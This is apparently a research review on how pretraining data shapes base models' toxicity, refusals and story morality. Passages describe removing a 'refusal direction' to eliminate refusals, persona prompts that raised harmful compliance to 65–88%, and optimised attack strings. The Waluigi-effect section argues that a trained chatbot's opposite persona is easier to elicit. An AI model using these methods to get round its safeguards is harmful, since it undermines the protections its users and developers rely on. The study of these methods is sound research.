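The quality runs are a control for the toxicity runs. Quality filtering removed up to 54% of C4 without making the models any less toxic, so a smaller dataset alone does not explain why toxicity fell after toxicity filtering.

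### How unevenly toxic text is spread

Removing whole sources from the Pile also changed the output. Removing books (7% of the data) lowered the share of toxic output after identity prompts from 4.6% to 4.0%, while removing code (19%) hardly changed it. A neutral predictor should behave this way if some sources contain far more toxic text than others.

The share of toxic text varies widely between pretraining sources. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA divided a corpus of 339 billion tokens into samples of 2,000 tokens and found 4.14% of them toxic. The share was 18% in BookCorpus2, which contains unpublished novels, and 11% in a collection of story-like web pages. It was under 1% in Wikipedia, GitHub and four other sources. The lowest share, 0.1%, was in NIH ExPorter, which describes medical research grants. A prompt that reads like the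 middle of a novel therefore resembles training text that was toxic about 180 times as often as text that reads like a grant summary.

The same team trained models on samples labelled as toxic or non-toxic, so that a user could specify in the prompt which kind of text to expect. Each label was a sentence placed before the sample, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The team labelled 90% of the toxic samples and 90% of those with toxicity scores below 0.1, and left the rest unlabelled. They trained another set of models on the same corpus with every toxic sample replaced by a non-toxic one.

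Replacing the toxic samples lowered the toxicity probability from 0.35–0.37 to 0.28–0.31 in models of 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters. The models trained with labels had seen all the toxic text, but their toxicity probability was 0.11–0.15 when the non-toxic label came before the prompt, compared with 0.30–0.34 without it. A few words of context thus reduced toxic output more than removing all the text that the classifier had marked as toxic. The conditional frequency of toxic text explains this much more easily than its overall frequency does, because text after the non-toxic label had always scored below 0.1 for toxicity in training.

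Gehman's team had tried a similar method, training GPT-2 further on documents labelled as toxic or non-toxic, but the non-toxic label lowered the model's unprompted toxicity probability only from 0.33 to 0.26. They used the labels in a short final stage of training, while Prabhumoye and colleagues used them throughout pretraining.

Further replacement had diminishing returns. In the smallest model, replacing 4.14% of the samples lowered the toxicity probability from 0.36 to 0.29. Replacing 8.07% lowered it to 0.25, and a stricter threshold that replaced up to 15% lowered it to 0.23. These diminishing returns also fit mirroring, since each additional batch of removed text was less toxic than the one before. Removing whole toxic documents lowered the toxicity probability by 4.6%, compared with 16% for replacing individual samples in a similar model.

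### Adding 4chan to C4

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* describes the most controlled experiment, which added toxic text instead of removing it. Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard trained versions of OLMo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in five-point steps and trained two models with different random seeds at each step. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so a reduction in clean text could not explain any increase in toxicity.

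They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements, both benign and hateful, about minority groups. They scored toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. With 10% 4chan data, the score rose from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts and from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen. Loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.60 to 2.62.

These rises are too large for simple mixing to explain. If a tenth of the continuations had come from 4chan and each of those had received the maximum score of 100, the result would have been 38.0 on RealToxicityPrompts and 47.3 on ToxiGen. Both observed scores are higher, and a reader who compared them with the overall share of 4chan text might conclude that the model amplifies toxicity.

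However, many of the prompts came from toxic sentences or hateful statements, which are probably more common on 4chan than in C4. Assuming that continuations in the style of 4chan would score 70 on average, the formula for $w$ reproduces the RealToxicityPrompts result if the prompts were typically 5.6 times as common on 4chan as in C4, and the ToxiGen result if they were 3.6 times as common. These ratios are plausible, but they were fitted to the results, so they show only that a neutral predictor could have produced such a rise.

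The rest of the curve could be a better test. Under the same assumptions, the ToxiGen score should go from 41.4 without 4chan to 45.9, 49.5, 52.4, 54.9 and 56.9 as the share rises to 25%, with each step smaller than the last. Li and colleagues plot the measured scores as bars without printing the values, and write that toxicity increased as the share rose from 0% to 20%. That fits the prediction, but it would also fit a straight line. The appendix tables cover general abilities, which changed little.

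A stricter test would measure $L$ instead of fitting it. Researchers could train one model on C4 alone and another on 4chan alone, then compare each prompt's probability under the two. Mirroring predicts that the mixed model's toxicity should rise most after prompts that are much more probable under the 4chan model than under the C4 model, and hardly at all after prompts that read like encyclopedia entries. A general shift towards cruelty would raise toxicity after both kinds of prompt.

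### Easier to clean up

Li's team tried to make the models less toxic in three ways, and the study's title comes from the results. They asked for respectful text in the prompt, trained the models further on human-style preferences between answers, or "steered" them by shifting their internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity.

| Method | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
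|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Request for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

After post-training, the model pretrained with 4chan data was in every case less toxic than the one pretrained without it. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up around 10% to 15% of the pretraining data, and it shrank at higher shares. A finished assistant's toxicity can therefore be a misleading guide to its base model's toxicity, since the base model trained on 4chan was the more toxic of the two before post-training.

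Li's team think that a model needs enough toxic text in its training data to form a distinct internal representation of it. They first tested this on a tiny network that had to represent twelve patterns in four internal dimensions, so the patterns had to overlap. A pattern overlapped heavily with others when it was rare in the training data, and less as it became more common. In OLMo, simple classifiers that read the activity of single attention heads distinguished toxic statements from harmless ones about one percentage point better, on average, when the training data included 4chan.

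Polite instructions are more typical of ordinary web pages than of 4chan, so a neutral predictor should expect less 4chan text after a written request to avoid toxicity. However, a model that only switched between the two sources could not do better than the C4 model given the same request. The 4chan model scored 24.8 on RealToxicityPrompts, lower than the C4 model's 31.0. It may have become better at recognising toxic text wherever it occurred, including in C4, and so better at predicting what follows a request to avoid it. That would explain the lower score without assuming that the model has a preference.

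Adding 4chan text made little difference when Li's team attacked both models with strings optimised to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the C4 model and 82% on the one with 10% 4chan, though such high rates left little room for an increase.

### The score on clean data

Even without any 4chan text, the models scored 31 on RealToxicityPrompts and 41 on ToxiGen. C4 still contains some toxic text, in quoted insults, arguments and fiction. The prompts also tend to elicit toxic continuations. When a model that has seen only a few abusive passages has to continue an abusive half-sentence, those passages are its best guide to what comes next.

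The classifier probably contributes too, especially on ToxiGen, where every hateful prompt concerns a minority group and a model can trigger a false positive just by repeating the group's name. These false positives would occur however much 4chan text the model had seen, so they would raise the starting score and leave less room for an increase. ToxiGen did have the higher starting score and the smaller rise. Researchers could measure the classifier's contribution by scoring real C4 passages that mention the same groups, or by having people read the flagged continuations.

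*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports the same problem in image generators. A generator trained only on images that four automated judges had all rated safe still produced unsafe images 13.6% of the time. With a ninth as much equally safe data, the rate was almost the same (13.8%). A generator trained on real images that one judge had rated safe produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. When the team trained the generators further on attractive pictures, again all rated safe, the unsafe rate rose in every case. The team suspects that more capable and realistic generators score as less safe, whatever is in the additional data.

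A preference for toxic text could give a model a nonzero toxicity score even after training on clean data, but the prompts and the classifier would also do this, and their effects are better established. Changes in the score between runs are therefore stronger evidence than the starting score.

### Removing facts and removing insults

In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train small models on at most 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that the challenge's supposedly child-friendly corpus contained racist and sexualised text, and that models trained on it could produce hate speech. The organisers have released a detoxified version. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that 3.39% of the corpus's sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them made models significantly less biased, while removing the same number of harmless sentences did not. When another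 language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases. The experiment supports the link between data and behaviour, but it measured social bias, not how often the models wrote toxic text.

Filtering seems to work better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological weapons produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to retrain to acquire it. The paper reports that filtering has not given such durable protection against toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. This may be partly because a laboratory procedure consists of many specific facts that a model can't easily guess, whereas an insult takes only a few common words, most of which a prompt can supply.

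Developers can change what follows harmful text instead of deleting the text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pipeline that scores web pages for harm and rewrites the harmful ones to explain the dangers while keeping useful facts. A neutral predictor trained on the rewritten pages should learn to follow a harmful opening with an explanation or a warning, because that is what usually follows one in the data. Other teams have altered the stories about AI in pretraining data.

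## Untuned models that refuse harmful requests

Base models write more abuse after an abusive prompt than after a polite one, but many decline when a prompt asks for help with a crime. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Three months later, *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested three base models and found that they often refuse.

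Kissane's team gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to each of three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion). On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The chat versions refused 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. Of the results on base models so far, this looks most like a tilt towards good conduct.

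### How the refusals were counted

A base model given only an instruction may continue with a second instruction, so the team formatted each request as a dialogue. The user's turn contained the request, and the model continued from the start of the assistant's turn. For Qwen, the team used the special markers that separate turns in its chat version. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its official markers, so the team changed them slightly. For LLaMA, the team used the plain labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT". The prompt for LLaMA's chat version normally also describes a helpful and polite assistant, but the team left out this description so that it couldn't influence the base model.

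A completion counted as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This rule misses refusals worded differently and wrongly counts replies that apologise and then comply. It also can't distinguish an objection from an admission of ignorance, because "I cannot" may begin either.

The team used greedy decoding, so they saw one completion per request. The 48% is the share of requests for which that completion was a refusal, not the probability that the model refuses. Suppose that after every request a model gives a 40% chance to the opening "I'm sorry" and 20% to each of three openings that lead to an answer. Greedy decoding would produce a refusal every time, because that is the most likely opening, although only 40% of random samples would be refusals. If the three helpful openings were a single opening with a 60% chance, greedy decoding would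 never produce a refusal. A small shift in the model's probabilities can therefore change the measured refusal rate a lot.

The first few words of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two older base models and had GPT-4 judge the output. Llama-2-7B wrote something harmful for 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B for 85.4%. When the team forced the replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Qi's team think the models learn this in pretraining as an ordinary pattern of language, because people who start to decline seldom go on to comply.

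Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues used phrase matching to identify refusals and found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), the same base model refused 47.5% of a different set of 200 harmful requests. A Qwen base model refused 97.5% of that set, and a base model from Mistral's Ministral family refused 29.5%.

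### The missing baseline

To show that these refusal rates depart from training-data frequencies, one would need to know how often speakers in the training text refuse similar requests in similar dialogues. None of these studies measured that frequency, and outsiders can't measure it for Qwen or Gemma because the training data are not public. The 48% refusal rate was surprising only because people had assumed that a model matching its training data would almost never refuse.

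The low refusal rate for harmless requests shows that the models were responding to the content of the request and not only to the dialogue format. But a neutral predictor would also refuse harmful requests more often if people decline to help with burglaries more often than they decline to suggest recipes. This would account for the observed rates only if the training text contains enough refusals in the right contexts.

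### Text from ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon posted many of its answers online, including its refusals. After that, Alibaba trained Qwen 1.5 and Google trained Gemma 2. Many of the refusals that Kissane's team collected from these two base models read much like a chat model's.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted typical chatbot phrases in three datasets: the Pile, which predates ChatGPT; Dolma, a newer public corpus of about 2.6 trillion tokens; and a set of example dialogues used for post-training. The table shows occurrences per billion tokens.

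| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Post-training dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 |

The best-known chatbot phrase occurs only about 730 times in Dolma, but overall frequency is again the wrong number for predicting how often a model will continue like a chatbot. The formula for $w$, which gave the chance that a predictor continues in the manner of a toxic source, also applies to chatbot transcripts. If transcripts make up a millionth of a corpus, and a dialogue with chat markers is a million times as likely to occur in them as elsewhere, a neutral predictor should continue in the manner of a transcript half the time.

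A less distinctive layout should have a weaker effect, and Šekrst found something like this. Šekrst tested the base version of OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on data similar to Dolma. When questions about its inner life came in a plain question-and-answer layout, which is common in human writing, only 0.8% of its samples were written in the first person as an AI. Of all the base model's first-person statements as an AI, 74% followed prompts that told a story about a chatbot. Layout still mattered after post-training, as removing the chat markers reduced the share of the final model's samples written as an AI from 34% to 5%.

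These experiments were about consciousness. For harmful requests, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that the same OLMo base model rarely refused, while all its post-trained versions almost always did. A little chatbot text in the corpus therefore doesn't guarantee a high refusal rate, at least in a model this small.

### Refusals from before ChatGPT

LLaMA 1 is the most useful of the three models that Kissane and colleagues tested, because Meta collected all its web text before ChatGPT's release. The other sources, such as books and code, supplied less than a tenth of the data and are unlikely to contain ChatGPT's refusals. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model doesn't need ChatGPT's answers in its training data to refuse.

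LLaMA 1 refused in short, blunt statements, while its chat version gave long explanations with a moral. Under some experimental conditions, LLaMA 1 often declined by claiming that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, which the team call an "incompetent refusal".

In the discussion under the post, one participant reported a test on Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile. With plain labels for the user and the assistant, it refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With the description that LLaMA's chat version normally receives, it refused all of them. The description introduces an AI assistant that "gives helpful, detailed, and polite answers to the user's questions", but doesn't mention refusing.

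Another participant had searched the Pile for refusals like Pythia's and found none. The exact wording may be absent, but people often write that they can't do something. A model that has never read a chatbot's refusal can still put one together from these apologies, excuses and admissions of ignorance. By Šekrst's counts, "I don't have time" occurs about 87,000 times in the Pile and "I don't have access" about 28,000 times. Base models use such common phrases even when completing a chatbot's sentence. When Šekrst had the OLMo base model complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with one of six words, it gave "access" 96% of the probability and "feelings" 0.1%.

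The jump from 13% to 100% is harder to interpret. Polite speakers are more likely than most to apologize when they get an awkward request, so a neutral predictor should refuse more often after the description. Greedy decoding may also have exaggerated the change, if the description only moved refusal from slightly less likely than the alternatives to slightly more likely. Kissane's team used greedy decoding, but the comment doesn't include the decoding method for Pythia. The test also lacks a figure for harmless requests under the same description. If Pythia had declined those too, the result would have little to do with harm, and many of its refusals were of the incompetent kind.

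A better control would compare harmful and harmless requests of equal difficulty. Instructions for making explosives are harder to write than a recipe, and a weak model might generate "I can't do that" for the explosives because people often say that about difficult things. If it refused harmless but equally technical requests, such as how to rebuild a gearbox, just as often, the refusals would not need a moral explanation.

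Untuned models could still have an aversion to helping with crimes that raises the odds of refusal in every condition. But the figures can be explained without one, and two sentences about an assistant's manners changed Pythia's behaviour far more than any such aversion apparently did without them.

### Filtered and rewritten data

Developers also change the training text directly. Participants in the discussion pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, and that Alibaba's pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen 1.5's pretraining data, so the participants could only guess that it was similar.

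Filtering training data can raise a model's refusal rate without adding any refusals to the data. Suppose the raw web contains 100 exchanges in which someone asks for help with a crime. The reply helps in 60, refuses in 10, and changes the subject in 30. A safety filter that removes 54 of the helpful exchanges leaves 46 exchanges, including all 10 refusals. A model that reproduced the frequencies in the filtered text would refuse about 22% of the time, instead of 10% without the filter.

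Two experiments show that altering pretraining text can change how a base model handles harmful prompts. *Safety Pretraining* combined filtering with rewritten web pages, refusal dialogues and text meant for moral education. Before any post-training, harmful prompts succeeded against its base model 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a standard one. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Harmful completions fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% with a second version of the method.

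These rates measure harmful output, so some of the improvement may come from harmless answers rather than refusals. Still, they show that a developer can produce most of what looks like good conduct in a base model by choosing its training data. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* suggests the same possible explanation for the refusals of its three base models, but it didn't examine their data.

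Filtering and chatbot text probably account for part of the high refusal rates in recent models and for the polished style of their refusals. Ordinary human writing must account for a larger share of the refusals in LLaMA 1 and Pythia.

### Assistants and henchmen

In that writing, whether someone agrees to help with a crime depends a good deal on who is asked. A base model continuing a dialogue has to predict a particular speaker, and the prompts in these tests called that speaker an assistant. One participant in the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too* remarked that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous.

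This suggests an experiment that nobody in the discussion reported running. Researchers could give a base model the same 100 requests and change only the label on the reply, from "Assistant" to "Henchman", "Pharmacist" or "Police officer". If refusals nearly disappeared under the "Henchman" label, the reluctance would belong to the assistant character. The model could still have a preference of its own, but this would show only if its henchmen refused more often than henchmen do in the text it learned from.

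Some indirect evidence supports the participant's guess. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes a chat model's usual assistant voice from other roles it can play. The researchers took this pattern from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activity of the base versions, which then completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive professions, including therapists and consultants. Completions of "I would describe myself as" more often mentioned being friendly, kind or helpful.

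Before post-training, the closest concept these models have to an AI assistant seems to be a helpful human professional. Text about therapists and consultants presumably contains few examples of them explaining how to build a bomb. A model that predicts such a professional's words after the label "Assistant" would decline many harmful requests even if its training data contained no text about or from chatbots.

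The same researchers measured how roles affect harmful answers in post-trained models. Qwen 3 32B gave more harmful answers after playing a demon than after playing an angel, although both roles were about equally far from its usual assistant voice. Across three chat models, harmful questions alone produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When the prompt also told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply, the rates rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. Developers had trained these models to refuse in any role, so a base model's refusals are probably at least as easy to change by changing the speaker's role.

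### A shared internal direction

Kissane's team also examined the models' internal activity as they process text. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The team averaged the activity over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then took the difference. The resulting "refusal direction" can be added to the model's activity or removed from it.

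Adding the refusal direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and could make them refuse harmless ones too. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals. Directions taken from the chat versions also worked in the base versions, so the team concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism that already existed. In LLaMA 1 the match was poorer, and removing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues had already found that harmful prompts activate the chat models' refusal direction in the corresponding base models, though they believed base models don't refuse.

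Du and colleagues tested the reverse transfer, from base to chat. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the chat version's own direction lowered its refusal rate from 98% to 1%, but removing the base version's lowered it only to 95%. The two directions had little in common. Transfer was also limited in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the models in the earlier study. Both sets of results are compatible if the base model responds to the signal the chat version uses, while post-training also adds something new. "The same direction" is therefore a fair description of how steering a base model works, but it overstates how much the two versions share.

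A refusal direction isn't evidence that a model has a preference. To predict when a speaker will decline, a model has to detect that a request is harmful and use that to predict the next word. A neutral predictor and a model that disliked harmful requests would both need this signal, and interfering with it would change how often both refuse.

### What "base model" now means

One participant in the discussion agreed that Qwen and Gemma had learned by predicting the next token, but disputed only that the tokens came simply from the internet. The source of the tokens matters more now, because a base model's pretraining text may already include thousands of demonstrations of how an assistant behaves.

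Developers now often add a stage called midtraining between the bulk of pretraining and post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a midtraining stage that deliberately included multiple-choice questions and, in some runs, extra synthetic text about AI. The study still classifies the resulting models as base models and reports their scores under that label.

Even without such a stage, one model's outputs reach later models' training data through the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a comparison of human and machine writing, notes that nobody can rule this out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. The paper treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text.

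Once an assistant's answers enter the corpus of a later base model, a neutral predictor of that corpus should also predict preferences that came from the assistant's post-training, so a difference between the base model's output and human text may not be a departure from its training data. The same would apply if the model's stories or advice were kinder than human writing.

Comparing a model's refusals with its own training text, including midtraining data, would help distinguish a preference for refusing from imitation of a chatbot. Among the models discussed here, only Pythia and OLMo come close to allowing this comparison. For the others, a high refusal rate could reflect either explanation, and the label "base" does little to settle which is correct.

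Another option is to train a model on text written before chatbots existed. *Introducing talkie* (2026) presents a base model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its developers point out that modern models are all closely related, because each learned from the web either directly or through other models' output. A refusal test on talkie would have to use requests that made sense at the time, perhaps for a poison or a way into a safe, and address them to a butler or a clerk. Researchers could then compare talkie's refusal rate with how often butlers and clerks in the training text turned down such requests.

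## Moral choices and villains in story continuations

Characters in ordinary stories often face moral choices, as when a butler refuses to fetch poison. Marks and colleagues give a short example from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job that he secretly wants himself. At the end, David writes her a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance of getting the job.

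They use the story to show that a predictor has to model its characters' beliefs and aims. The story is only one sample, so it doesn't show how often those characters behave badly. A selfish ending is also likely from any writer once a story has mentioned a hidden rivalry. To measure whether the model favors such endings more than people do, researchers would need a few hundred endings from the model and as many from people who had read the same opening. A limited search found no study that does this for a base model, or that compares its rates of villainous and benign endings with those in a matched corpus. Several studies have made part of this comparison.

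### The same prompts for people and models

*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) has a suitable design, but it studies an assistant rather than a base model. It extends a collection of prompts and human stories from a Reddit writing forum with stories that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote for the same prompts. The model's stories were more positive than the human ones, and their scores varied less. Post-training could explain both differences. Adding a base model's stories would allow comparison with both the assistant's stories and the human ones. Xu's team lacked a human baseline when they measured GPT-2's toxicity on story prompts.

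However, positive language is a poor guide to good conduct. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) labelled 300 sentences from science fiction plot summaries and 300 written by GPT-2, both for sentiment and for whether they described behaviour that breaks social norms. The two labels matched for only 53% of the sentences. A cheerful sentence can describe a theft, so a study of moral choices needs readers who judge what the characters do.

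### How often GPT-2's characters broke norms

Peng's team briefly trained copies of the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, each on one of three story collections. The training was ordinary text prediction, so the resulting models were still text predictors, but of a mixture of web text and stories. The team gave each model sentences from its collection and kept the sentence it wrote next. At least three crowd workers then judged whether that sentence described norm-breaking behaviour, and the team used the majority judgement.

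| Collection | Contents | Continuations judged | Norm-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 52,666 five-sentence stories about everyday life | about 50 | 58% |
| Plotto | 900 plot points from a book for fiction writers | about 50 | 73% |
| Science fiction | 2,276 plot summaries from fan sites | 300 | 27% |

The models' sentences broke norms 58% of the time in stories about jogging and school tests, compared with 27% in stories about space wars. The study doesn't report how often the human-written sentences in each collection break norms, so we can't tell whether the models did so more often than people. The 58% is also based on about 50 judgments, which gives it a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

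The norm-breaking category is also broad, and includes a sentence about a man who thinks himself morally superior to his family because he is rich. Workers judged each sentence on its own, although Peng's team point out that heroes often do violent things for good ends. The same workers could have provided the missing baseline by judging a few hundred of the sentences that actually came next in the stories.

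In two further experiments, the team varied the share of unpleasant text in the training data, using online comments and reviews instead of stories. GPT-2 wrote toxic continuations 57% of the time after training on toxic comments alone, and 33% of the time when half the comments were toxic. For negative reviews, the figures were 76% and 36%. Halving the share of unpleasant text in the training data roughly halved its share of the output, as one would expect from a predictor. The share was always lower in the output than in the training data, perhaps because the brief training left much of GPT-2's earlier behaviour in place.

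The study mainly aimed to reduce norm-breaking text from GPT-2, and it shows that a model's output can shift noticeably with little loss in predictive performance. The team penalised the story models whenever a classifier flagged a sentence as norm-breaking. By the workers' count, the norm-breaking share fell from 58% to 23% for everyday stories, from 73% to 53% for Plotto and from 27% to 18% for science fiction. Perplexity barely changed, with its largest rise equivalent to less than 0.03 nats per token.

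### Good and bad acts on request

In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) measured how well models write moral and immoral acts when told which kind to write. Crowd workers wrote 12,000 short stories to a fixed plan. Each story has a social rule, a situation and a character's goal, followed by two acts that achieve the goal, one following the rule and one breaking it, each with a consequence. In one story, James wants to tire out his energetic dog, and the rule is that owners should keep their pets on a leash.

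The team trained several pretrained models on these stories and had people rate 200 outputs per task. BART, which was pretrained to repair damaged text rather than continue it, wrote acts best. It followed the rule 69% of the time when asked for a moral act and broke it 62% of the time when asked for an immoral one. With so few ratings, chance could explain that gap. The gap grew to 78% versus 59% when the prompt also included the act's consequence. Another model, T5, wrote plausible consequences for 85% of moral acts and 68% of immoral ones.

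Emelin and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have a "moral positivity bias", because most of the interactions in their training data probably follow accepted rules. If so, the models are better at good behaviour because they have read more of it, which is compatible with neutral prediction. Bad behaviour may also be the harder task, because most ordinary acts keep most rules, and breaking a particular rule while still reaching the goal takes a more specific idea.

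These scores measure ability, and a model could write convincing cruelty whenever asked but hardly ever write it otherwise. The dataset also can't provide a natural rate of moral or immoral acts, because by design it contains one of each for every situation.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) comes closer to free storytelling. It concludes that off-the-shelf GPT-3 "is not informed by knowledge of human morality", and it tests a way to make generated stories more ethical. The researchers gave a language model the first sentence of a five-sentence story and had it continue. Delphi, a second model trained on human moral judgments, ranked the candidate continuations and favoured the more ethical ones. Reranking can make stories more ethical even if the first model writes only as much wrongdoing as people do, so an improvement does not show that the model writes too much. Testing that would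 require comparing its unranked stories with the human endings.

### Violence that depends on one word

In the best-known test of violence in story continuations, *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and counted 66 continuations as violent. With "Christians" in place of "Muslims", the rate was between 13% and 15%. They sampled from the model's full distribution, so truncated sampling can't explain the result.

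A continuation counted as violent if it contained any of about 25 keywords, even as part of a longer word. Read literally, this rule would match "relaxed" because it contains "ax" and "established" because it contains "stab". It would also count a continuation printed in the paper in which two men order "two shots of vodka". Such mistakes inflate the rates for all religions, so they don't explain the large difference between Muslims and Christians.

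The keywords also can't distinguish attackers from victims. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) repeated the test on a debiased version of GPT-3, whose continuations about Muslims were violent only about 3% of the time. In 27% of its violent continuations, the characters from the prompt were not the perpetrators. If the same percentage applied to the original GPT-3, its Muslim characters committed violence in about 48% of continuations instead of 66%.

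Even 48% is far above the rate for Christians and shows a severe prejudice in the output. But nobody measured how often violence follows such openings in GPT-3's training text, so the figure doesn't show that the model favors violence more than that text would predict. The text includes jokes that begin with people walking into a bar, reports of terrorist attacks and anti-Muslim propaganda, all of which make violence more likely after the word "Muslims". A general preference for violence should have affected stories about Christians too.

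Small changes to the context had large effects. When Abid and colleagues put a short sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the opening, the share of violent continuations fell from 66% to 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the six most effective. "Calm" made no significant difference, but "luxurious" did, because it led GPT-3 to write about restaurants and money. The most effective adjectives thus worked by changing the subject of the story, as expected from a predictor when a new sentence makes a different kind of text more likely.

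### Recognising right and wrong

Newer research shows that base models contain a good deal of moral knowledge. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four base models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". When asked directly whether each claim was true, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did little better than chance, and the 70-billion-parameter one was right about 75% of the time.

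The team then used a method that needs no human labels. It starts with a few random true-or-false labels and searches for a full set in which the labels don't contradict each other and the model can predict each one from the rest. With this method, all four models agreed with human judgments on at least 81% of 2,024 claims. On a separate test of everyday morality, the Mistral model improved from 67% to 96%. The base models evidently held moral knowledge that direct questions didn't bring out.

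Thrillers illustrate why this isn't a preference for good endings. A thriller's author has to know that poisoning is wrong in order to make the poisoner a villain, have him hide the bottle and send a detective after him. A model needs the same information to predict thrillers. It would label poisoning as wrong and still write poisonings as often as they occur in thrillers.

The same study also shows the difference between what people approve of and what they describe. The models wrongly rejected fewer statements that various groups *should* have a certain right than matching statements that the groups do have it. A predictor can learn from the same corpus that people think the poor should have a right and that the poor often lack it, and a story about poverty may draw on both.

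*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for moral knowledge in the internal activity of 14 models, half of them base models. The team used a theory from psychology that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they computed a direction in the model's activity from short scenarios, much as Kissane's team had done for refusals. The directions also separated Reddit posts in ways that matched human labels. This structure formed during pretraining, and post-training changed parts of it.

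A direction for care helps a model distinguish a story about cruelty from one about betrayal, but it doesn't determine which one the model will write. Yu and colleagues shifted the models' moral judgments by adding a direction to their activations, so the models use this information. But a neutral predictor would also use it, as with the refusal direction.

The same team describe Simmons's work on "moral mimicry" (2022) as evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person prompting them. A predictor should do this, since people with different politics defend their views differently. But the work concerns the reasons people give, not how often characters in stories do good or harm.

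### Why villains might accumulate

A story could also turn dark because of the way plots work. Cleo Nardo made this argument in 2023 in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after the rival of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo claims that once developers have trained a chatbot to play a well-behaved character, the opposite character becomes easier to bring out. The reasoning relies on patterns that models learn from ordinary text, so it should also apply to base models.

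Rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with that topic. Nardo imagines a novel that opens with a man assuring a questioner that he hates croissants. A reader would suspect that he secretly loves them and will join a rebellion. Fiction also often gives heroes an opponent with the opposite qualities, such as Cruella de Vil, who opposes the dog lovers in *101 Dalmatians*. *Waluigi effect*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, also lists "Evil All Along", the plot in which a trusted character turns out to be the villain, among the effect's causes.

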